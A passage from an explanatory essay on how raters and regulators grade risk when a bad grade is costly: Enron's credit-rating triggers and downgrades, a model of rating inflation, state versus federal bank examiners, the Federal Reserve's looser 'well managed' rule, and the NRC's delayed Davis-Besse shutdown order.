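| Marlin trust | $915 million | A low share price and a junk rating from any one agency |
| Note held by a partnership | $690 million | An S&P rating of BBB− |

The agencies knew about Osprey and Marlin. S&P had allowed for such arrangements by adding $2 billion to $4 billion to Enron's reported debts when it calculated the rating. None of the agencies knew about the $690 million note, and their analysts told the Senate staff that they had never specifically asked whether Enron had other triggers.

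Senator Carl Levin said at a hearing that Enron's share price had fallen below the Osprey level in May 2001 (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Rating the Raters*, 2002). From then on, one junk rating would make the $2.4 billion repayable. When Levin asked Barone, "You were the tripper?", Barone replied, "We could have been, sure," agreeing that his agency could have triggered the repayment.

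### The last weeks

In early October 2001, Enron warned Moody's and S&P that it would write off about $1 billion of bad investments and reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It announced both on 16 October. The next day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that partnerships run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had been hiding losses and debt. Enron disclosed an SEC inquiry on 22 October, and Fastow left two days later. The ratings then fell in small steps:

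| Date in 2001 | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ |
| 29 October | Baa2 | BBB+ | BBB+ |
| 1 November | Baa2 | BBB | BBB+ |
| 5 November | Baa2 | BBB | BBB− |
| 9 November | Baa3 | BBB− | BBB− |
| 28 November | B2 | B− | CC |

On 2 November, Barone told investors on a conference call that S&P had "a great deal of confidence there are no more surprises to come". He later conceded that Enron's managers had told S&P they didn't know what else might turn up.

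Around 5 November, Enron told the agencies that Dynegy, a financially stronger competitor, planned to take it over. The deal would bring $1.5 billion in cash and $1 billion in secured loans. But Moody's found that the terms made it easy for Dynegy and the banks to withdraw, partly because the merger agreement had rating triggers of its own. On the evening of 7 November, its rating committee decided to cut Enron to Ba2, a junk rating.

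Moody's told Enron of the decision the next day. Enron replied that the deal was about to improve, and Moody's held back its announcement. Michael Carpenter, who ran Citigroup's investment bank, called Moody's chief executive to say he was worried about a downgrade. A senior Moody's manager then met executives from Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase, including J.P. Morgan's chief executive, William Harrison. The banks, which were financing the merger, agreed to put in $500 million of new equity and to remove the rating triggers and some of the other exit clauses. On 9 November Moody's published Baa3, the lowest investment-grade rating. Diaz testified that Moody's changed its decision because of the new terms, not the calls. S&P and Fitch said they had received no such calls.

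S&P's cut to BBB− on the same day triggered repayment of the $690 million. The agencies learned of the trigger only from Enron's quarterly accounts on 19 November, and Enron told S&P that its current managers hadn't known about the obligation either. S&P reaffirmed Enron's investment-grade rating the next day without asking about further triggers. By then bond investors were pricing in a default. Jonathan Macey, a law professor, testified at the hearing that the price of Enron's senior bonds fell from 85 to 35 in the two weeks before the final downgrade. On 28 November, as the merger collapsed, all three agencies cut Enron to junk.

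### When a rating causes the default

The agencies mainly argued that Enron had lied to them and that the merger, which they thought likely, would have justified an investment-grade rating. They did not argue that they had kept the rating up because a downgrade would have caused the default. Diaz said Moody's knew what a junk rating would do to Enron and would not have held back for that reason. The vote on 7 November supports this, although Moody's never published the result.

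Macey, the witness who made the argument about self-fulfilling downgrades, described a game of chicken in which a company signs contracts that make a downgrade fatal and then dares the agency to issue one. This makes it hard to say what the correct rating is. Suppose an agency gives investment grade to companies with less than a 10% chance of defaulting in the next year. One company has $2 billion in cash and owes $1 billion this year, but a junk rating would make another $3.3 billion repayable. Its chance of default is 5% with an investment-grade rating and 80% with a junk rating, so either rating would be accurate if the agency published it. More research into the company cannot settle which rating is correct, because the rating itself affects the chance of default.

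A rating trigger can bankrupt a doubtful borrower, whereas an evacuation order doesn't make a hurricane more likely. A threatened downgrade can also strengthen a borrower's position. When Moody's told Enron that it was about to publish a junk rating, the banks improved the merger terms, and Moody's then decided that the junk rating was no longer right.

An agency can partly avoid the problem by stating what its rating depends on. In its announcement of 9 November, S&P said that Enron's investment grade was "predicated" on the merger, and Fitch said it would expect to cut Enron to "highly speculative grade" if the merger failed. Investors who read these statements had a fair idea of the danger, but the contracts and regulations depended only on the letter ratings.

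The circularity also does little to excuse the earlier ratings, because a cut from BBB+ to BBB in 2000 would not have set off any of the three triggers. Diaz said that Moody's would probably have rated Enron lower for a few years before the collapse if it had known the truth. Enron hid a great deal, but the Senate staff found that the agencies had missed things they could have checked. S&P's analysts had not read the shareholder document that named one of Fastow's partnerships and his role in it. The agencies also accepted Enron's claim that it couldn't separate its trading profits from those of its other wholesale businesses, and none threatened to withdraw its rating.

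This looks more like carelessness than deliberate under-rating. Moody's decision on 8 November to withhold the junk rating may be an exception, and the new merger terms plausibly explain it. Macey blamed the carelessness on regulation. Companies had to buy ratings regardless of quality, so an agency could increase its profits by doing less work.

### A model of agencies that sell the label

Opp, Opp and Harris (2010), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. A single agency rates many companies, some with good projects and some with bad ones. The average project loses money, so investors won't buy unrated bonds. The agency can pay for information, which reduces its error rate *a* from one half, no better than tossing a coin, towards zero. It gives each company an A or a B, and only A-rated companies can sell bonds and pay the fee. If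 *G* and *B* are the shares of good and bad companies, the agency's revenue is

(1 − *a*) × *G* × *x* + *a* × *B* × *y*.

Here *x* is the revenue that a good company adds. The term *y* is negative because investors who expect some A-rated companies to be bad demand more interest from every A-rated company, and the agency must then lower its fee to keep the good ones as customers. Mistakes therefore cost the agency money, so it pays for information and reports it truthfully, even though the companies it rates are its customers.

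Suppose regulators let banks hold less capital against A-rated bonds. Banks will accept a lower interest rate on them, and the agency can charge the issuer for the saving. The saving depends only on the rating, so it is the same for a bad bond as for a good one.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, half the bonds are good and add 10 each to the agency's revenue, while each bad bond rated A subtracts 20. The agency can either identify the bad bonds perfectly, at a cost for every bond it checks, or rate every bond A.

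| Agency's average profit per bond | No regulatory reward | Reward of 14 per A-rated bond |
|---|---|---|
| Check simple bonds, at a cost of 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Check complex bonds, at a cost of 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Rate every bond A without checking | −5 | 9 |

Without the reward, the agency checks both simple and complex bonds. With it, the agency still checks the simple ones but rates all the complex ones A without checking. Rating a bad bond A still loses the agency 6, so it would avoid doing so if it could identify bad bonds for free. Half the bonds are bad, so checking avoids an average loss of 3 per bond. That justifies checking a simple bond, which costs 2, but not a complex one, which costs 4.

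The model therefore predicts that the same agency will rate ordinary company bonds carefully and complex securities generously if regulators treat an AAA rating the same on both. Investors in the model know that the label on a complex security contains no information, but they pay for it because it reduces the capital they must hold. Reputation can't discipline the agency, because nobody was relying on its research. Smaller rewards make the agency gather more information if most companies are good, and less if most are bad.

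### Evidence for the model and for simpler explanations

About 60% of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage loans and pay some investors before others, had AAA ratings, against 1% of company bonds. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence, because the investors who are paid first do have a safer claim. Opp and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a study by Griffin and Tang. It found that the AAA-rated portions of CDOs were on average 12.1% larger than the agency's own model implied, and that the CDOs with the largest upward adjustments later did worst. The agency therefore underrated the hazard by its own standard, though this doesn't show that regulation was the reason.

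Other studies link credit ratings to the rules that rely on them. Strahan and Kisgen found that after American regulators recognised another agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, and its ratings began to count under the rules, a rating one step higher lowered a company's cost of capital by 0.42 percentage points. Stanton and Wallace found that ratings of securities backed by commercial mortgages became inflated in the years before the 2008 crisis, after rule changes made high ratings more valuable.

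The usual, simpler explanation for inflated ratings is that issuers pay the agencies, so the agencies rate them too favorably. This can explain much of the inflation even without a regulatory reward for high ratings. An issuer can collect several opinions and publish the best one, which inflates ratings most for complex securities because agencies disagree more about them. The Opp model's prediction about complexity therefore also follows from this simpler explanation. A few banks also arranged a large share of mortgage securities, so each had far more influence over an agency than Enron did.

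Issuer payment alone doesn't explain as well why company bond ratings stayed strict for decades under the same system, or why sophisticated banks bought securities whose ratings they had reason to distrust. There is also some evidence against ratings shopping, since at least two of the three main agencies published ratings on 99.7% of subprime and similar mortgage securities issued between 2001 and 2007. But an issuer that needed two ratings could still leave out the worst of three. The issuer-payment and regulatory explanations are compatible, and the best evidence for the regulatory one comes from rule changes.

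Enron fits only part of the model. The agencies repeatedly refused its requests for an A rating, so they were hardly selling it the rating it wanted, but they did limit how much information they gathered.

### Disclosing triggers and removing ratings from the rules

Moody's published a report on rating triggers in December 2001 and began to examine the triggers more closely. In January 2002 the SEC told companies to consider disclosing contract terms under which a downgrade could make payments due early or require collateral. Disclosure addresses surprises like the $690 million note, but a rating with triggers attached still affects the credit risk it is meant to measure. In August 2008 the insurer AIG disclosed that a downgrade could lead to demands for more than $10 billion of collateral. The agencies downgraded it on 15 September, and the government rescued it the next day.

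Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further by requiring federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness. In the Opp model, removing the regulatory reward for a high rating also removes the agency's incentive to collect fees from issuers without checking their credit quality. But the section applies only to federal regulations. State insurance regulators still use ratings to set capital requirements, and private lenders can still write rating triggers into their contracts.

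Finding a substitute for ratings has also been difficult. Macey proposed credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand over government bonds. Steven Schwarcz, another law professor at the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, objected that new issues and most private deals have no market price to calculate a spread from. Opp and colleagues add that once a rule depends on market prices, the prices will partly reflect the rule. For banks using the standard approach, the capital rule that American regulators adopted in 2013 needs no substitute because it gives nearly all company loans a risk weight of 100%, as Basel I did. This leaves no rating to inflate, but banks again need the same capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one.

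## State and federal bank examiners grading the same banks

American bank examiners work for the government and, like the Las Vegas restaurant inspectors, bear none of the costs of a bad grade themselves. State and federal examiners take turns grading thousands of small banks on the same scale. Comparing their grades can show whether public raters still respond to costs that fall on others.

The scale's name, CAMELS, comes from the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners visit the bank, review its loans and meet its managers, then grade each component and the bank as a whole from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A 1 or 2 means few concerns, and regulators call a bank with a 4 or 5 a "problem bank". A worse grade can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium. Regulators also consider the grade when they decide whether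 to approve a merger or a new branch, lend to the bank in an emergency or admit it to a government support programme. More than 8,500 institutions receive these grades, which are highly confidential, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

### A timetable that works like an experiment

A simple comparison of state-graded and federally graded banks would be misleading, because American banks can choose their regulators by choosing a charter. A bank with a national charter answers to the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). If weak banks seek out lenient regulators, a difference in grades may reflect differences between the banks rather than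 between the examiners.

The Riegle Act of 1994, which Congress passed mainly to cut red tape, led to a way around this problem. It let federal agencies accept a state examination in place of their own, so federal and state examinations began to alternate at most state-chartered banks. Examinations take place every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares each bank's federal grades with its own state grades, using records of about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Because the timetable determined which examiner came next, federal examiners were not especially likely to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

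Grades were worse by 0.095 points on average when a federal examiner was in charge. That is only a tenth of a grade, but a bank's grade seldom changes, and the difference is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's grades over time. It is easier to see in the number of changes each side made:

| Change in overall grade | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 | 2,281 |
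| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 | 844 |
| Upgrades | 1,332 | 1,619 |

Federal examiners made 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners and 2.2 times as many serious ones. State examiners made more upgrades, but these mattered less. Only banks rated 1 or 2 stay in the rotation, so an upgrade moved a bank from 2 to 1. The gap between the examiners was largest for management, the component that depends most on their judgement.

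Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits after federal examinations, although the differences were small. Some of these figures began to change in the two quarters before the federal examiners were due. If banks prepare more carefully for the stricter examiner, the grades understate the true difference in strictness.

### Which grades were more accurate

The federal grades are not necessarily right. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012), which represents the state agencies, objected to an earlier draft on this point. It also argued that the examinations were not independent, because state and federal examiners share findings and often attend the same meetings, especially before a downgrade. This cooperation makes it harder to attribute a grade to one side, but it should also bring the two sets of grades closer together, so it doesn't explain why they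 differ.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for an answer in what later happened to the banks. A bank was more likely to become a problem bank if its federal grades had been worse than its state grades. A gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40% higher likelihood, after allowing for the bank's past grades and for how much the examiners disagreed in either direction. This evidence is weaker because a "problem bank" is simply a bank with a grade of 4 or 5, and that grade may have come from the same federal examiners who had been harsh before.

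*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) also examines outcomes that do not depend on a grade. The gap between federal and state examiners' grades was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks repaid less of their 2008 bailout money, and where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at larger discounts. But when the analysis combined these measures with the share of problem banks, the link with failures vanished and the link with bailout repayments was no longer statistically significant. A weak state economy could also cause both bank failures and disagreement among examiners. The article acknowledges that it can't show that leniency caused the losses, and that the ideal number of problem banks is not zero. The abstract of the 2013 draft stated that inconsistent regulation makes rules less effective, but the published article says it "may" do so.

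Before the rotation began, federal examiners, who are stricter than state examiners, took part in every examination. Afterwards they led only every other one, and the banks' grades improved by about 0.08 points relative to those of similar banks outside the rotation. The banks also reported fewer bad loans.

The evidence therefore favours the federal grades, at least for small banks. Federal examiners were sometimes lenient with large ones. The CSBS letter quotes minutes of an FDIC board meeting in November 2008, when the OCC was close to shutting Citigroup's national banks because they were running out of cash. The OCC had graded the group's liquidity 3. John Dugan, who headed the OCC, explained that it had given the 3 in anticipation of the rescue that the board was about to approve. Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chair, replied that her agency did not grade other banks that way. S&P had similarly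 based Enron's investment-grade rating on a merger that had not yet happened.

### Why state examiners were more lenient

The first of three explanations tested for the gap was concern for the local economy. If a bank closes or a larger one from another state takes it over, the state may lose jobs and lending. The gap was about 50% wider when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% wider when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. This was the largest effect in the study, and it suggests that state examiners respond to harm that falls on their neighbours.

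The second possible explanation was that state examiners lacked skill. Their ratings were closer to federal ones in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced staff, though the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Lack of skill could also explain part of the unemployment result, because a less able examiner would miss more problems in a recession, when there are more to find.

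The third was corruption, including the "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. States where more examiners later moved to jobs in finance, as estimated from CVs on a networking website, had stricter examiners, the opposite of what a revolving door would produce. General measures of corruption in state government did not predict leniency either.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues find no support for the corruption explanation, but their measures were crude. They treat a later job in finance as a sign of an able examiner, so the benefits of ability could be hiding some harm from the revolving door. State banking departments also charge banks supervision fees that rise with size, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. State leniency was about 30% greater for banks one standard deviation larger. States may be trying to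 keep fee-paying banks from switching regulators, but the leniency could also arise because large banks employ more people and are harder to understand. The abstract of the 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) attacked, had listed capture by the industry among the explanations.

State examiners may also be more lenient because a state that delays a closure keeps the jobs for a while, and the national insurance fund bears much of the eventual loss. In the terms of the evacuation model, the state bears a large share of the harm from declaring a hazard and a small share of the harm from missing it. The FDIC runs the insurance fund, so it has the opposite incentive. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Federal Reserve does not run the fund and was just as strict.

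Agarwal and colleagues suggest rules that automatically bring in a more distant supervisor during a downturn, when local examiners are most lenient. Another remedy, tested in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, is to change who appoints and pays the rater.

### The Federal Reserve's new meaning of "well managed"

The state examiners applied an existing scale leniently. In 2025 the Federal Reserve kept its standard for giving the largest banking groups a bad rating, but changed the consequences of getting one.

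Since 2018 the Federal Reserve has rated the parent companies of large banking groups, most of which have at least $100 billion in assets, on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Each component is rated "Broadly Meets Expectations", "Conditionally Meets Expectations", "Deficient-1" or "Deficient-2". Deficient-1 means the company's problems put its future soundness at significant risk and it can't fix them in the normal course of business. Deficient-2 means the problems already threaten its soundness.

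By law, a group that counts as "well managed" and meets some further conditions has privileges that others lack. It may underwrite and deal in securities, and it may buy certain financial companies without asking the Federal Reserve first. Under the 2018 system, a group lost its "well managed" status if it received a single Deficient rating of either kind. Randal Quarles, a former vice chair for supervision, called this the "ascetic principle", according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

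The Federal Reserve Board proposed a looser rule in July 2025 and adopted it on 5 November by six votes to one. Since January 2026, a group with one Deficient-1 rating can still count as well managed, while two Deficient-1s or one Deficient-2 still disqualify it. The Board also dropped its presumption that any Deficient-1 would lead to an enforcement action, and now decides case by case.

In its final notice, the Federal Reserve (2025) reported that 17 of the 36 groups were not well managed in the third quarter of 2025. Seven of the 17 parent companies would pass the new test, but four of those groups would still not qualify as well managed because of separate ratings, such as a poor CAMELS grade at one of their banks. The other three would qualify straight away. Risk.net's *Fed’s new LFI regime most lenient since 2020* reported that the share of groups classed as not well managed was set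 to be the lowest since at least 2020.

The Board argued that the old test gave implausible results. Nearly half of the groups failed it, although large banks had done well in that year's stress test. The groups that failed even had a higher ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets than those that passed, by about three percentage points. In the Board's rating systems for other banks, no single component determines the result. Under CAMELS, for example, a bank can get a 3 for one component and still get a 2 overall. The Board also wanted to remove an obstacle to growth. Groups grew by about 3.5% in the year before they lost the status and by 1.1% in the year after, though the Board accepted that the problems behind the downgrade might have caused the slowdown.

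The capital figures are weak evidence about management. Congress made "well capitalized" and "well managed" separate requirements, and a group that can't freely buy other companies may have more capital because it has fewer ways to use it. Several critics pointed out that the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, would have counted as well managed under the new rule. The Board replied that the failure involved much broader problems than the parent's "well managed" status.

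Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025), he described a group with material weaknesses in capital planning, enough for a "conditionally meets expectations" rating, and a Deficient-1 for governance because of serious failings in cybersecurity and internal audit. Under the change, that group would still count as well managed. Barr also thought the change unlawful, because the statute requires a satisfactory management rating if regulators give one, and he considers the governance and controls rating to be one. The Board answered that all three components cover aspects of management and none of them is a management rating.

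### Repair or concession

The old rule was flawed because it treated a group with one Deficient-1 rating the same as a group with three, and it was inconsistent with the rules for other banks. The Board made the change openly, after asking for comments, and kept the definition of Deficient-1, so examiners can still record the same problems. Because the law reserves the privileges for "well managed" groups, the Board could not restore them to a group without classifying it as well managed.

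But the Board did not show that the new threshold was better. It relied on its experience since 2018 without giving figures on how groups with a single Deficient-1 later fared, which would have been the best evidence. The Board itself had raised the possibility of an overall rating, which would have let supervisors weigh one bad component against the others. It dropped this option, which Barr called more moderate, because no commenter supported it. Ending the presumption of enforcement also went further than fixing the threshold required, because it applies even to groups with several Deficient-1s.

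Industry groups supported the change and stood to gain from it, but that doesn't prove they caused it. The small banks' trade association, whose members compete with the large groups, opposed it. The change is best described as fixing a real fault on thin evidence and giving the banks some extra relief.

The change could even lead examiners to rate more honestly. An examiner who hesitated to give a group its first Deficient-1 because it would block acquisitions now has less reason to hesitate. Any pressure on examiners is likely to move to the second Deficient-1, which now has the more serious consequences.

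### The 2026 revision of CAMELS

A similar dispute followed over CAMELS itself. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the banking agencies set common standards, proposed to stop giving management special weight in a bank's overall grade. It also proposed a threshold of "material financial risk" for management ratings, according to Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026). Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reported that the banking industry wanted stricter limits on downgrades and possibly no management rating. But the risk specialist Clifford Rossi warned in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026) that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss early signs of trouble.

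The rotation study partly supports both sides. State and federal examiners disagreed most about management, so the management grade depends more than the others on who gives it. But an examiner's judgement can also catch a problem before it appears in the accounts. The proposed threshold would not necessarily remove that discretion. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the FFIEC had not defined "material financial risk".

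The FFIEC (2026) announced the final version of the revised CAMELS rating system on 4 December 2026, calling it the first comprehensive revision in 30 years. The revised system keeps the six components and the overall grade but concentrates on risks that would materially affect a bank's finances. Each agency still has to adopt it. The OCC expects to publish its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the old system until then, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

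## The delayed shutdown of the Davis-Besse reactor

Nuclear inspectors in the United States, like bank examiners, lose no money when they find a problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down, and the owner then loses the income. In November 2001, NRC staff drafted such an order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio because they thought parts of its reactor had probably cracked. The NRC never issued the order, and the plant ran until February 2002. The next month, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

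### The warning about cracked nozzles

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, in which water at high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel. The reactor's lid is about six inches of that steel, lined underneath with thin stainless steel. Tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. A crack along the length of a nozzle lets a little water leak out. A crack around a nozzle is more dangerous, because if it goes all the way round, the pressure can shoot the nozzle out of the lid, and the cooling water will escape through the hole. If the emergency cooling also fails, the fuel may melt.

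Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four reactors. At two of them, both at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, some cracks ran around the nozzle. On 3 August 2001, the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of all 69 pressurised water reactors. The NRC asked the owners of the 12 most at risk to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required shutting down the reactor.

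NRC staff had already taken cost into account when they set the deadline. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the agency's inspector general, said the date had no scientific basis. Staff chose it to give owners five months to plan a shutdown and book scarce equipment and specialists. By November, ten of the 12 reactors had passed an inspection or had one planned before the deadline. The NRC gave 19 extra days to an eleventh, D.C. Cook 2. That reactor had already been shut for about a month that autumn, which reduced its operating time, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

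FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to delay the shutdown until the end of March 2002, when it planned to stop the reactor to refuel. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might affect the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio and would expose inspectors to more radiation. During a routine 42-day refuelling, the plant spent about $23 million on replacement power, or $550,000 a day. Before electricity deregulation, an owner could pass most of the cost of a forced shutdown on to its customers, but by 2001 shareholders bore more of it.

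FirstEnergy also argued that its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 gave reasonable assurance of safety, but its photographs were too poor to convince the NRC's staff. On 19 November the staff wrote that all six other reactors of the same make had cracks, and that there was "a more than reasonable likelihood" that Davis-Besse did too.

### The draft order and the compromise

The director of the NRC's reactor office had sent the draft order to his superior on 16 November, and the commissioners received it on 21 November. The draft stated that "a potentially hazardous condition exists" and required FirstEnergy to shut the reactor by 31 December and inspect the nozzles. The NRC's lawyers had no objection. But the commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be safe on 31 December and unsafe a few days later, and the staff had no good answer. The assistants could have asked the same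 about any deadline, including one in February, because the risk from a growing crack builds up gradually.

On 27 November a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. That afternoon FirstEnergy sent an offer to shut down by 16 February, the earliest date for which it could get new fuel. It would also lower the water temperature from 605°F to 598°F and have an operator ready to start the emergency cooling by hand. One NRC official later told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", since a slightly cooler reactor would barely slow the growth of any cracks in seven weeks. NRC staff thought the operator would make a real difference, but they had wrongly assumed that the operator would have no other duties.

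A group of 12 to 16 NRC staff met on 28 November and voted twice. In the first vote, three people voted to issue the order rather than accept FirstEnergy's offer. The manager running the meeting then asked whether they thought a nozzle would shoot out, or some other serious event would occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The three dissenters told the director that they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order. The staff couldn't give the inspector general any notes of the meeting, and the NRC didn't send FirstEnergy its reasons until December 2002.

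### The risk estimate and the guidelines

The NRC had no numerical rule for shutting down a reactor, so its staff used the one for judging changes to a reactor's licence. That rule is based on the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the fuel. The NRC would generally refuse a change that raised this frequency by 1 in 100,000 per year or more. It would consider an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 after further analysis, and would usually accept a smaller one.

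The estimate for Davis-Besse was the product of two numbers: how often a nozzle would shoot out, and the probability that the fuel would then suffer damage despite the emergency cooling. The NRC put these at 1 in 50 per year and 1 in 370, which gives

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year.

This was more than five times the limit, and it would have roughly doubled the plant's existing risk of core damage. FirstEnergy used the same second number but a much lower first one:

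| Estimate | Nozzle shoots out, per year | Added core damage frequency, per year | Compared with the limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | 1 in 390 | 1 in 143,000 | 0.7 times |
| NRC, before adjustment | 1 in 29 | 1 in 10,900 | 9 times |
| NRC, November 2001 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 18,500 | 5 times |
| NRC, averaged over a year (2004) | 1 in 50 for seven weeks | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 times |

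Most of the difference came from how much credit each side gave past inspections. FirstEnergy assumed that an inspection would miss a leaking nozzle only 5% of the time, so it concluded from its earlier inspections that a large crack was unlikely. The NRC gave those inspections little or no credit, which made its first estimate about 13 times as high. An NRC analyst then replaced a cautious assumption about cracking with a best estimate, which cut the figure by about 40%. FirstEnergy had also left the four nozzles at the centre of the lid out of its estimate because it considered them immune to the dangerous kind of crack. Three of the four turned out to have cracks right through the wall.

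The average in the last row appeared only in February 2004, after GAO and three engineering professors advising it had challenged the NRC's number. The NRC argued that the added risk lasted seven weeks and was zero for the rest of the year, so the annual average was within the guideline. The professors compared this to a driver who drives at 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, keeps the car in a garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10.

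The NRC was right that a short exposure is less dangerous than a permanent one. But its guidance for temporary situations, such as running a reactor with some equipment out of service, suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million for the whole period. The NRC estimated the risk for the seven weeks at 1 in 200,000, ten times that limit. Officials replied that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

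Neither FirstEnergy nor the NRC included corrosion of the lid in its risk estimate, and the NRC didn't calculate a margin of error. The professors thought the margin would have been so wide that the estimate was of doubtful value. Officials later disagreed about how much the estimate had influenced them. But when the staff explained the decision on 30 November, they conceded that the delay did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five safety principles. They said it met the remaining principle, that the risk of core damage should rise very little, but their own estimate of the rise was five times the guideline.

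### The hole in the lid

FirstEnergy shut the reactor on 16 February 2002 and found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it didn't go through the wall. This was no worse than the NRC's staff had predicted. But in early March, workers repairing the nozzles found a cavity beside one of them, about five inches long and four to five inches wide, that went through the full six inches of ordinary steel. Only the lining, less than a third of an inch thick, was holding in the water, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

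The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so an inspection in December would have found a hole nearly as large. The delay left the reactor running in that condition for up to seven more weeks. In May 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months. In tests on a spare lid at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, however, one imitation cavity burst at 2,700 pounds per square inch and another at 2,000, which is below the reactor's operating pressure of 2,185.

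The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. In 2006 the company agreed with the Justice Department to pay $28 million and accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in late 2001. The evidence the NRC's staff weighed was therefore less reliable than they knew.

### Green until the hole was found

Since 2000 the NRC has also used colours to grade the safety problems its inspectors find. This system is separate from the international scale for nuclear accidents. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red are increasingly serious. Where the NRC can calculate the risk, a finding becomes white if it adds 1 in a million per year to the core damage frequency, yellow at 1 in 100,000 and red at 1 in 10,000.

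The owner has to correct the problem behind a green finding but faces no extra inspection. A white finding normally leads to a supplementary inspection, a yellow one to a broader inspection, and a red one to an examination of how the whole plant manages safety. Owners pay for the NRC's inspection time by the hour, and the colours are public, so a white finding costs them money and hurts their reputation in a way that a green one doesn't. Owners can present their own calculations before the NRC settles on a colour above green, and those calculations can affect which colour it chooses. FirstEnergy's and the NRC's estimates for the nozzles differed by a factor of nearly eight. If the estimates had been for an inspection finding, FirstEnergy's would have made it white and the NRC's would have made it yellow.

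Davis-Besse received only green grades until workers found the cavity, despite signs of trouble. The coolers for the air around the reactor had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but staff cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Rust particles collected in the air filters. Leakage from unknown sources rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but inspectors did not pursue it because the NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak beside the cavity was only about 0.025 gallons a minute.

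Cost is a poor explanation for these green grades. According to GAO, the inspectors on site did not know what rust and boric acid could indicate, and their superiors sent fewer inspectors to a plant they considered a good performer. These look like honest errors. FirstEnergy's conduct is harder to excuse, because for over a decade it had put off changes that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly to avoid their cost.

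The NRC was slow to assign the higher grade. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, complained that the NRC had still not rated the damage more than nine months after its discovery. The NRC assessed it as red in February 2003. By then the rating made little practical difference, because the plant was already shut and the NRC (2002) had told FirstEnergy that it needed permission to restart.

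### The dispute over cost and proof

The inspector general, Hubert Bell, concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonable standard of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant. Its proper standard was reasonable assurance that the public was safe.

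There is good evidence that the staff considered the cost. According to an internal memo of 21 November, FirstEnergy's president had told the director of the reactor office how much an early shutdown would hurt the company. A senior official told the inspector general that the staff had thought about the large cost to FirstEnergy, particularly if an inspection found no cracks. The director defended this on the grounds that reducing unnecessary burdens on owners was one of the NRC's formal goals, and he thought it right to consider the "business case" as long as the plant remained safe.

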